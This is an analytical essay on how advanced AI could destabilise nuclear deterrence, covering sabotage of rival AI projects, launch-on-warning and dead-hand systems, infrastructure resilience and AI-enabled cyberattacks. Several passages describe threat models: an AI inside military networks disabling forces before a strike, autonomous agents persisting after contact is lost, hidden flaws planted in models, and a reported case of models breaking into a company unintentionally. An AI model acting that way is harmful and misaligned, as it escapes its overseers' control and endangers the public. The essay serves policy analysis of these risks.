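The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing is still highly centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. Both could be right, because destroying an AI industry requires far more attacks than delaying its largest training runs. A six-month delay might be enough for a state that could repair its networks or catch up in that time, but a state with no such plan would face the same choice again when the delay ended.

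Delay also becomes harder once a model is finished. A trained model is a set of files, so destroying the data centre that produced it does not destroy copies stored elsewhere. The owner could also move its work into hardened underground sites or spread training across many locations. Hendrycks and Khoja think building such defences would take so long that it would make the owner less competitive. Delaney suggests that a saboteur could plant hidden flaws in a model, or only claim to have done so, which might stop the owner trusting it with military tasks. A flaw planted before the model was copied would be in every copy.

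Retaliation is the main risk for the saboteur. Delaney thinks China might reasonably fear a fierce response to any attack on American soil, partly because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. Rehman notes that the United States has not said whether it would treat private AI laboratories as off limits in a conflict, although hacking one or poisoning its data could be a serious provocation. A saboteur could therefore cross an American red line without knowing it.

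MAIM's defenders would reduce this danger by starting with mild sabotage and by putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that MAIM would still lack some of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja say those features include reliable retaliation and knowledge of who attacked, and they reply that sabotage can deter an AI project even if nobody can trace it. That may be true, but untraceable sabotage could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

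### When the AI is already inside

MAIM is about stopping an AI project before it succeeds. A state that finds an adversary's AI already in its power grid or military networks has a much harder problem, and the arguments for early sabotage do not easily apply to it.

Bombing the adversary's data centres might not remove software already running on the threatened state's own computers. If that software could act without outside instructions, it might keep running after its makers lost contact with it. If it had been set to shut down the grid when contact was lost, the strike would cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

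An AI inside a state's military networks might also detect preparations for a strike and switch off the state's forces first. If it had a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the strike could succeed at most 70 per cent of the time, even if nothing else went wrong. In the earlier model, a strike had to succeed more than 75 per cent of the time to be worth considering.

An attack could still make sense if the adversary had gained access but needed a better model to keep systems down. Sabotaging the next training run might keep the adversary's control incomplete, but the adversary could retaliate with the access it already had. The threatened state could also try to remove the adversary from its networks, which would not require attacking anyone's territory.

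Acting is therefore easiest and most likely to work early, when the state has the least evidence of a threat. By the time an intruder has shown what it can do, the state may have excellent evidence but little to gain from a strike.

### What would push leaders to attack

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND report by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, identifies four variables that affect the pressure on states to attack over AGI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how effective preventive action would be, its cost, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, so the framework also covers a state that fears coercion more than invasion.

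AGI could push each variable in either direction:

| Variable | Pressure to attack is higher if | Pressure to attack is lower if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Automated research quickly turns a small lead into a lasting one | AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, so rivals can catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Progress depends on a few large data centres | Computing is dispersed and copies of the model survive |
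| Cost of an attack | Sabotage is cheap and hard to trace | The victim has nuclear weapons and is likely to retaliate |
| Inevitability of conflict | Leaders expect a stronger rival to make intolerable demands | Leaders expect the rival to show restraint |

The RAND report finds that the danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Leaders who thought they could stop such a shift without starting an all-out war might risk an attack. Clark infers from this that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely. A RAND exercise reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives this some support, as participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

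Even so, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), an earlier version of the analysis, judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It also found that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly may have better weapons and defences than its rival, so it would lose less by attacking. The threatened state might then face a first strike just as it was about to catch up.

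### Three precedents

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

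American intelligence had expected China's first nuclear test to come later and to use plutonium. Debris from the explosion showed that the bomb used enriched uranium, from a plant that analysts had thought was further behind. A strike on the plutonium programme alone would have missed the material for the first bomb. China has not used a nuclear weapon in the six decades since, which supports the decision to wait. But its arsenal now limits what the United States can do to it, as supporters of an attack had feared.

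Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor, but Iraq's later enrichment work was secret and spread over several sites. Outsiders learned the full extent of that work only when inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters of the raid can fairly say that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics can say that the raid replaced a visible programme with a larger, hidden one. A bombed AI company might likewise hide or scatter its computers.

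Neither China in 1964 nor Iraq in 1981 had nuclear weapons, so attacking a nuclear-armed rival's AI would be more dangerous than either case suggests. Japan in 1941 was closer to a state that expects to lose its options. The United States had cut off its oil, and the Japanese navy had enough fuel for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders had good reason to think that waiting would weaken them, but that did not make an attack a good choice. Pearl Harbor damaged the American fleet but not America's capacity to build another, and Japan lost the war. Karl Mueller uses Japan to show that desperation can lead a state into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel similarly desperate.

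### Sabotage as a game

Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. These invented numbers have the same structure. If the United States and China both cooperate, each gains 3. If only one commits sabotage, it gains 4 and its victim gains nothing. If both do, each gains 1. Each country is better off committing sabotage whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

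The contest becomes less stable when Root lets the countries play repeatedly. This is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. A likely explanation is that if one country can gain a decisive advantage in the race to AGI, its rival may never get the chance to punish it. Pre-emptive strikes probably add to the instability because each country has to fear being attacked if it cooperates for another round.

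The shared dangers that Root adds can make cooperation possible in the same example. Suppose that any sabotage costs both countries 2, because they become too hostile to work together on preventing accidents and misuse. A country that sabotages alone now gains only 2, so it does better to cooperate if its rival cooperates. But if its rival sabotages, it gets −2 by cooperating and −1 by sabotaging too. So it should cooperate only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will.

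In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and think the term describes the race to superintelligence better than "prisoner's dilemma" does. They argue that the beliefs that might motivate the United States to race also make racing extremely dangerous, because a rival that shared them would have good reason to fight before the race was over. The same argument applies to sabotage, because a state that sabotages its rival and continues its own project gives the rival strong reason to sabotage it in return. Delaney expects that a state worried enough to attack would also accept limits on its own AI, which would make a settlement easier.

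### Are the fears justified?

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory helps explain preventive war, doubts that AGI would give states good reason to start such a war. In a chapter of the 2025 RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country without AGI could still threaten the cities of a country that has it, if necessary with nuclear weapons smuggled in or hidden under the sea.

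Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the stakes. A state that falls behind in AI therefore keeps some bargaining power and has less reason to fight before it declines. Fearon also objects to arguments that credit AGI with whatever power an attacker would need. If AGI could have any such power, the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI research, including one's own, because no government could be trusted with the result.

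This reassurance has limits. Fearon has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. He also accepts that a country able to clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its rival's could gain a large conventional advantage, at least for a while. Smuggled nuclear weapons could restore deterrence, but they would also create new dangers, because if they were discovered during a crisis, they might look like preparation for an attack.

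Mueller's chapter in the same volume starts from the possibility that leaders will not share Fearon's confidence. He lists three ways to discourage a preventive attack: make it likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive. These can conflict. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, advises states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Leaving a project exposed may reassure a rival, but it also makes sabotage easier. Mueller notes that an attack that requires and risks little can be tempting even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

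China might also not want to sabotage American AI. Mueller thinks it could prefer to let the United States make the discoveries, then steal or copy the results and use them more effectively. He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring, though companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on making its AI industry more resilient and countering new AI-enabled weapons, however the race turns out.

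## The case for surviving an attack instead of striking first

A threatened state can keep its deterrent without attacking its rival's AI by making a disabling attack by the rival likely to fail, which would remove most of the rival's reason to try one. One approach is to make the nuclear response so fast or so automatic that nobody could block it in time. Another is to ensure that the country keeps running, and its leaders stay in contact with their forces, after the main networks go down. These approaches conflict because a hair-trigger force may fire when communications fail, even though a resilient country could repair them instead.

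### Launch on warning

Launch on warning gets a state's missiles out of their silos before the enemy's warheads land, and an order sent in the first few minutes may get through before the attacker wrecks the communication links. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows the use of nuclear weapons if Russia has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it. The United States also keeps the option to launch on warning, and the Pentagon's reports on China describe a Chinese effort to acquire it.

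Leaders who receive warning of an attack have only minutes to decide how to respond. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for checking a warning and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles cut it to single digits. That probably overstates the change for countries with infrared satellites, which can still detect the launch. Even so, leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. American officials had days to decide during the Cuban missile crisis, and they discarded some of the most dangerous early proposals.

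AI could make attack warnings more or less reliable. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects it to help operators recognise a faulty sensor, but warns that they may rely on it too much. If a state's policy is to launch on warning, one convincing false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Launch on warning also works poorly against an adversary whose AI is inside the command network. A disabling attack may involve no missiles, so the sensors would detect nothing. If missiles did follow, an adversary that controlled the sensors could hide them. A government could cover these cases only by treating a spreading network failure as a warning of attack, but networks fail for reasons unrelated to an attack far more often than enemies launch missiles.

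The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that American plans for damage limitation give Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. Elbridge Colby, who is leading a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy, reportedly wants to give damage limitation less weight. That might reduce their incentive to launch early, but he also wants more options for regional nuclear war, which the association thinks would make nuclear war more likely.

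### Delegating the decision in advance

A leader can authorise commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with the capital and believe an attack has begun. Goldstein and Salib predict that if AI-enabled drones made it easy to kill the president, the United States might give launch authority to more people. President Eisenhower set a precedent in the late 1950s when he allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them no time or means to reach him.

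Delegation needs no new software, so it gives a hacker little to attack. But it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war, and most of them would know less about the situation than the president. If ten commanders each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of launching by mistake or without permission, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 1 per cent a year, or 26 per cent over 30 years.

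In October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 was out of contact with Moscow when American ships dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. According to one crew member, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but other officers calmed him down. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing. An AI that cut a submarine's communications during a crisis could put the crew in a similar position.

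### Weapons that fire unless told not to

Goldstein and Salib also think more nuclear states might build "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically. In one version, a command centre sends the weapons a coded message at regular intervals. Each valid message restarts a countdown, and the weapons launch if it runs out. This design is less cautious than the Soviet Perimeter system, which required signs of a nuclear attack.

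Such a system is attractive because blocking communications would cause retaliation instead of preventing it. A rival government would therefore have good reason to leave the link alone, or even to protect it. But an AI that acted for no state, or a third country that wanted the two rivals to fight, could start a nuclear war by jamming one signal.

Accidents could also trigger a launch. If one missed hourly message were enough, and messages failed by chance once in a million times, the risk of an accidental launch would be about 0.9 per cent a year and 23 per cent over 30 years. Waiting for several missed messages would help against brief glitches but not against faults that persist. The loose circuit card at F.E. Warren in 2010 cut off contact with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes, longer than a half-hour countdown. A countdown of several days would allow time for repairs, but an attacker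 could use that time to find the weapons or dictate terms.

An automatic launcher is a computer system, so an adversary's AI might disable it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that a state could program its weapons on isolated computers before launch so that they needed no further contact, though he considers this dangerous. Isolation would make an intrusion harder, but it would make a mistaken launch harder to call off.

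The most extreme option that Goldstein and Salib describe is a threat to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter, in which the climate collapses. Missile defences would be useless against it. However, the detonation might not cause a nuclear winter, because the soot in most nuclear winter studies comes from burning cities, and a remote stockpile would burn much less. Goldstein and Salib call all these measures "extraordinarily dangerous" and do not recommend any of them, but they expect a sufficiently frightened government to consider them.

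### Does automation make threats more believable?

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation could make nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed rival easier to believe. A computer does not take into account whether a launch is suicidal unless someone programs it to. A leader who switches on an automatic system gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Some American writers want such a system for defence, to guarantee retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that an aggressor would use one to keep other countries from intervening.

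*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) draws its evidence from three British survey experiments. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, President Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

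| Did automating the threat... | 800 members of the public (2023) | About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | 117 members of Parliament (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO attacked? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Reduce support for attacking? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No |

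Participants in the first experiment were told explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. The second experiment left out that statement, which may be why its effect on support for attacking was weaker. The politicians' answers are the most puzzling, because they were less willing to attack even though they didn't think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or may have found it a better excuse for backing down. Each politician also read both versions, so some may have reacted to the obvious contrast.

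The results give leaders some reason to be tempted by automated threats, but they don't show that such threats would work in a real crisis. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants still supported attacking. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might also make threats of nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack more believable, but they did not test this.

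### Pledges to keep humans in control

The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Russia has made no such pledge. In late 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The US Congress also called for a human "in the loop" in section 1638 of its defence act for the 2025 financial year.

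AI Frontiers argues that these promises were easy to make because no leader would give up such an important decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can make it. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI to make nuclear decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will automate launch in ordinary times. But a government might still do so if it expected an attack to kill its leaders or cut them off, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

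The pledges also allow both launch on warning and delegation, because a person still decides. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, questions how much control that person has if AI wrote the assessment and left too little time to check it.

### Raising *r* without raising *q*

In the earlier model, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *q* the chance that the threatened state strikes first. A mistaken launch counts towards *q*, since it does the same harm to the controlling side as a deliberate one. As before, the controlling side stands to gain 10 or lose 1,000. These invented figures compare a hair trigger with an extra communications channel:

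| The threatened state's position | *r* | *q* | A disabling attack pays if *r* is below | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent channels | 4% | 2% | 3% | No |
| Launch on warning, with working sensors | 10% | 8% | 9% | No, but only just |
| Launch on warning, with sensors the attacker can blind | 4% | 8% | 9% | Yes |
| A fifth independent channel, which the attacker can close nine times in ten | 14% | 2% | 3% | No |

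A hair trigger helps deterrence only if it raises *r* by more than it raises *q*, and it does harm if the attacker can blind the sensors. The fifth channel improves deterrence much more than a hair trigger does.

The controlling side also benefits from that channel, because a threatened state that trusts its communications is less likely to strike first out of fear of losing its forces. At a *q* of 8 per cent, the controlling side's expected loss from being struck first is 80, eight times what it would gain by disarming its rival.

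Five channels would not be enough if the controlling side valued disarming its rival at 200 instead of 10, because a disabling attack would then be worthwhile whenever *r* was below about 18 per cent. The fifth channel must also be separate from the others, which it might not be if the same contractor or AI coding tool produced the software for all five. Fearon thinks redundant communications and secure control systems should be a priority even with current technology.

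### Running a country without its networks

In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller borrow the idea for their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, which draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its long-term options open, not to win the race or slow it down. If American AI companies could keep working after an attack, and American forces could counter new AI-enabled weapons, a rival would gain less by attacking.

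Power, water and transport need the same kind of protection. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, recommends disaster recovery, training for the population and preparations for "operating in degraded modes", or with some systems down. For example, a water company might keep valves that workers can turn by hand, and a power company might send crews to its substations with radios that do not use the public network. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. In 2019 Congress ordered a pilot programme to study how analogue and manual devices could protect the electricity grid.

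Manual operation works only if the equipment still has hand controls and enough people know how to use them. Many companies have cut the field crews they would need. A company that keeps these crews pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the country, so governments would probably have to fund or require them. Some services, such as mobile phone networks, can't be run by hand, and shops that lose electronic payments need customers with cash.

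Even partial fallbacks weaken an adversary's power to coerce. The threat of a blackout that would do 500 units of harm can force a state to accept any demand that would harm it less than that. If manual operation cuts the blackout's harm to 150, the state should refuse any demand that would do more harm than 150. Fallbacks also help against an adversary that makes a series of small demands. A state facing an outage that would do 100 units of harm would rather accept a demand that does 50, but if it can reduce the outage's harm to 40, it does better to refuse.

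Much of this preparation has to happen before a crisis. Predd and colleagues found that participants in a RAND exercise about a robot insurgency wanted stronger infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan in place beforehand. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that resilience could be a strategic advantage as harmful AI incidents become more common. Resilience might appeal to a country that has fallen behind in AI, because such a country can train repair crews and install manual controls without having the best models.

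### Reviewing nuclear systems for new flaws

A nuclear fail-safe review is an independent, periodic search for ways a country might use its weapons by accident, by misunderstanding or without authority. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the Pentagon in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that consider AI.

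Isabelle Williams, who wrote the organisation's proposal, argues that AI undermines the older reviews' assumptions that systems mostly behaved as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement remained central. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, so it may influence a nuclear decision without being part of the launch system. AI developers generally don't know how nuclear operations work, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

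These reviews concentrate on preventing launches that should not happen. A state worried about a disabling attack also needs to know what could stop a launch its leaders had ordered, which is the other half of the "always/never" requirement. The findings would need unusually good protection, because a list of unrepaired flaws would be useful to an attacker.

### Mutual restraint

Mazarr doubts that any country will suddenly gain enough power to disarm its rivals. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* predicts that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. It argues that Cold War stability came from each side's confidence that it could retaliate, and that threats to sabotage a rival's AI would undermine this kind of confidence.

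Mazarr calls the alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would make this part of its public doctrine. The two countries could also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. It would also watch Chinese progress closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind.

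Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. Resilience does not solve the commitment problem, but it makes promises easier to accept, because a country that can absorb an attack loses less if its rival cheats. The plan is weakest if progress is sudden, because repair crews and spare networks take years to build. Mazarr also concedes that a single, dramatic threshold could change how both governments see the race.

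A promise to leave AI projects alone would also not address the main danger to the threatened state. That state would gain more from a promise to stay out of its nuclear command network, although neither side could easily check whether such a promise was being kept.

### Nuclear threats against non-nuclear attacks

A state can also try to deter a disabling attack by threatening a nuclear response. American policy is deliberately vague. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. The 2022 review, the last formal one, mentioned only a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences. The Pentagon's new strategy review could change this, but it was still under way on 2 October 2026, according to International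 Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

Russia's 2024 doctrine is more specific. It allows, but does not require, nuclear use if an adversary's actions against critical state or military facilities would disrupt a nuclear response. The wording does not specify a method of attack or a number of deaths, so it could cover a cyberattack that killed nobody. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, which would rule out a nuclear response to a purely digital attack. Foreign analysts have long debated whether China would keep that pledge if its nuclear forces were attacked.

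Threats of nuclear retaliation are hard to believe when an attack kills few people, and some scholars think it would be irrational to carry one out in response to a cyberattack, as Schwartz and Horowitz note. Fearon is more confident that a nuclear state could resist serious coercion, if necessary by using a few nuclear weapons at a time.

The number of deaths matters less if the target is the command system, because such an attack may precede something worse. In the model, a state fights only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its adversary is hostile. A break-in at a command centre might make it that sure, though a blackout in one region probably would not. But if the attack on the command system succeeds completely, the state can no longer carry out its threat to retaliate. The threat is therefore most useful against an attacker who expects only partial success.

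Declaring a threshold has its own risks. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned of a "commitment trap", in which a president who has hinted at nuclear retaliation feels bound to carry it out to protect the country's reputation. A precise threshold might also encourage an adversary to do anything that falls just short of it.

Resilience makes nuclear threats over blackouts even harder to believe. A government that has shown it can keep hospitals and water pumps running for months without the grid cannot easily claim that a blackout threatens the nation's survival. It loses some of its ability to deter attacks on the grid with nuclear weapons, but it also needs that ability less. It can save its nuclear threats for attacks on the forces and command links it could not do without.

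## How far AI can take and hold control of infrastructure

People who expect nuclear deterrence to survive AI and people who expect it to fail disagree first about how much of a country's infrastructure an AI could take over, and for how long. No AI is known to have held a national grid or a military network against its owners. The evidence comes from what human hackers have done to power systems, how AI models perform on hacking tasks, and how quickly defenders have recovered.

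### What states have done without advanced AI

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that American officials link to the Chinese state, though China denies involvement. Investigators have found traces of the group in power and water companies, including in Guam and near other American military bases. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, three American agencies warned that such hackers might be positioning themselves for disruptive attacks. American officials think the aim is to slow a military mobilisation.

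Investigators disagree about how well Volt Typhoon has kept its access. In mid-2025, National Security Agency (NSA) officials judged that the group had failed to keep it, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. But The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that in February 2026 Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, a company that investigates intrusions into industrial systems, said the group was still active and that there were compromised sites "we will never find". Lee thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the intruders, but that water utilities probably never will.

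Both could be right if the government cleared the sites it knew about and missed others. Dragos also has a reason to emphasize the threat, because it sells this kind of protection, while the NSA has a reason to play it down, because it is partly responsible for providing that protection. Governments evidently think the threat remains. A joint advisory in April 2026 still named the group, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

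Public evidence so far shows that Volt Typhoon has achieved only hidden access, the lowest of the four degrees of control. Dragos found that in 2025 the group went beyond stealing files from office networks to interact with devices connected to industrial equipment. The sensor data it took would help someone plan an outage, but the group has not been caught causing one.

On 23 December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, after months inside the companies' networks. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, but the companies had to run without some of their automatic controls for months. The hackers attacked again late on 17 December 2016, hitting a transmission substation and cutting off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption for a little over an hour. Joe Slowik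 of Dragos later argued that the 2016 attackers had also meant to damage equipment as crews restored the power, but had made mistakes.

In both cases the attackers could disrupt the grid once but could not keep it offline. *Layered Ambiguity*, an essay by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a different approach in 2022, when hackers from Russian military intelligence timed power cuts to coincide with missile strikes. The cuts only had to cause brief confusion, because the missiles did the lasting damage.

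### The Caracas power cut

The most recent and least clear case is from 3 January 2026, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump said the lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise we have". Former officials saw several signs of a military cyber operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026).

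General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command was among the agencies that supplied "different effects" to open a path for the raid that captured Maduro. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency's cyber operations had helped special forces locate Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Neither man said that hackers had turned off the power.

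The claim that hackers cut the power during Maduro's capture rests on a hint from Trump and on unnamed officials. Those officials told *The New York Times* that intrusions had cut the power and disrupted air defence radar, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*. They said the hackers restored electricity within minutes, although some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was seized had none for up to three days.

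Bombs may have caused much of the outage. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of serious damage at three or more substations. Experts thought this damage alone could have caused the outages. Hurel adds that graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines, played a part. Physical damage probably caused the longest outages, because a grid usually recovers faster when its equipment is intact.

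Even if hackers did cut the power, Venezuela's grid was an unusually easy target. A single dam, Guri, supplies 70 to 80 per cent of the country's electricity, and in 2019 a fire on the lines from Guri to Caracas blacked out most of the country. The Caracas operation is therefore good evidence that a state can combine a cyber operation with a raid, but little evidence about whether anyone could keep a well-maintained grid switched off.

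### Why cyberattacks have stayed small

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, offers an explanation for this modest record in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026). He argues that states have almost always used cyber weapons tactically, for limited gains in one place, even though people have long described them as strategic. He identifies three constraints. Attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do. Secrecy rules make planning cumbersome, since a commander may not be cleared to know that a useful tool exists. And there are too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

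Sulmeyer thinks AI agents, which pursue goals with some independence, will ease all three constraints, especially the shortage of experts. He considers that shortage the main reason cyberattacks have not had broad, sustained effects.

Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September that the military receives far more requests for cyber operations than it can fulfil (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). For the Caracas operation, retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery estimated that American planners needed months to prepare the cyber targets and only days to prepare the physical ones. At that pace, a state can prepare a few cyberattacks for one night, but not hundreds.

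An attacker with enough experts can also partly overcome the problem of prediction, if it cares about the overall damage rather than which targets fail. Suppose an AI attacks 200 utilities, and each attempt has an independent 60 per cent chance of working. The attacker can expect about 120 outages, and 19 times in 20 the number will be between 106 and 134. It can predict the overall damage quite well without knowing which towns will lose power.

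If the same AI has to close four independent command channels, it closes all four only 13 per cent of the time, which leaves an 87 per cent chance of retaliation. The earlier model put the threshold for a disabling attack at about a 1 per cent chance of retaliation. Sulmeyer's argument is therefore much stronger for coercion through civilian systems than for disarming a nuclear rival.

### What AI can do now

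The 60 per cent figure in that example comes from a real test by Irregular, an AI security company, which gave leading models expert-level hacking challenges. The models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and reached 60 per cent by late autumn that year, according to Just Security. Models have improved since. In July 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview model as able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

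People have also used AI in real attacks. Lawfare reports that a Chinese government hacking group used Anthropic's Claude to automate an operation that compromised several targets, and that activists used Claude in February 2026 to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from Mexico's government. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had intended them to. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

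Governments and companies expect worse cyberattacks very soon. In June the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the timeline was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August about hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure. Some of these companies sell security products or AI, which gives them a commercial interest in such warnings that the intelligence agencies don't have.

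These measurements mostly cover how well AI can break in. A hacking challenge usually ends when the model succeeds, and it seldom includes a defender who changes passwords and pulls out cables. Stealing 150 gigabytes from a government also requires much less than controlling its power stations, because a thief doesn't need to understand how the equipment works or stay in the system afterward. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) described the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-enabled attacks as still unknown in November 2025. The break-ins of 2026 have made it clearer how well AI can get in, but not how well it can take and keep control of infrastructure.

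### Agents that copy themselves

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University think keeping control of infrastructure may be easier than it looks. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), they consider software that plans and carries out cyber operations without human supervision, and argue that it could cause a catastrophe well before anyone builds superintelligence.

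Dubber and Lazar first argue that states have reasons to build these agents and aim them at infrastructure. Governments already see threats to electricity, fuel and water as a way to coerce stronger rivals. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates if its government is destroyed or cut off from the internet, which might appeal to states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect these incentives to push states into deploying agents before testing them properly.

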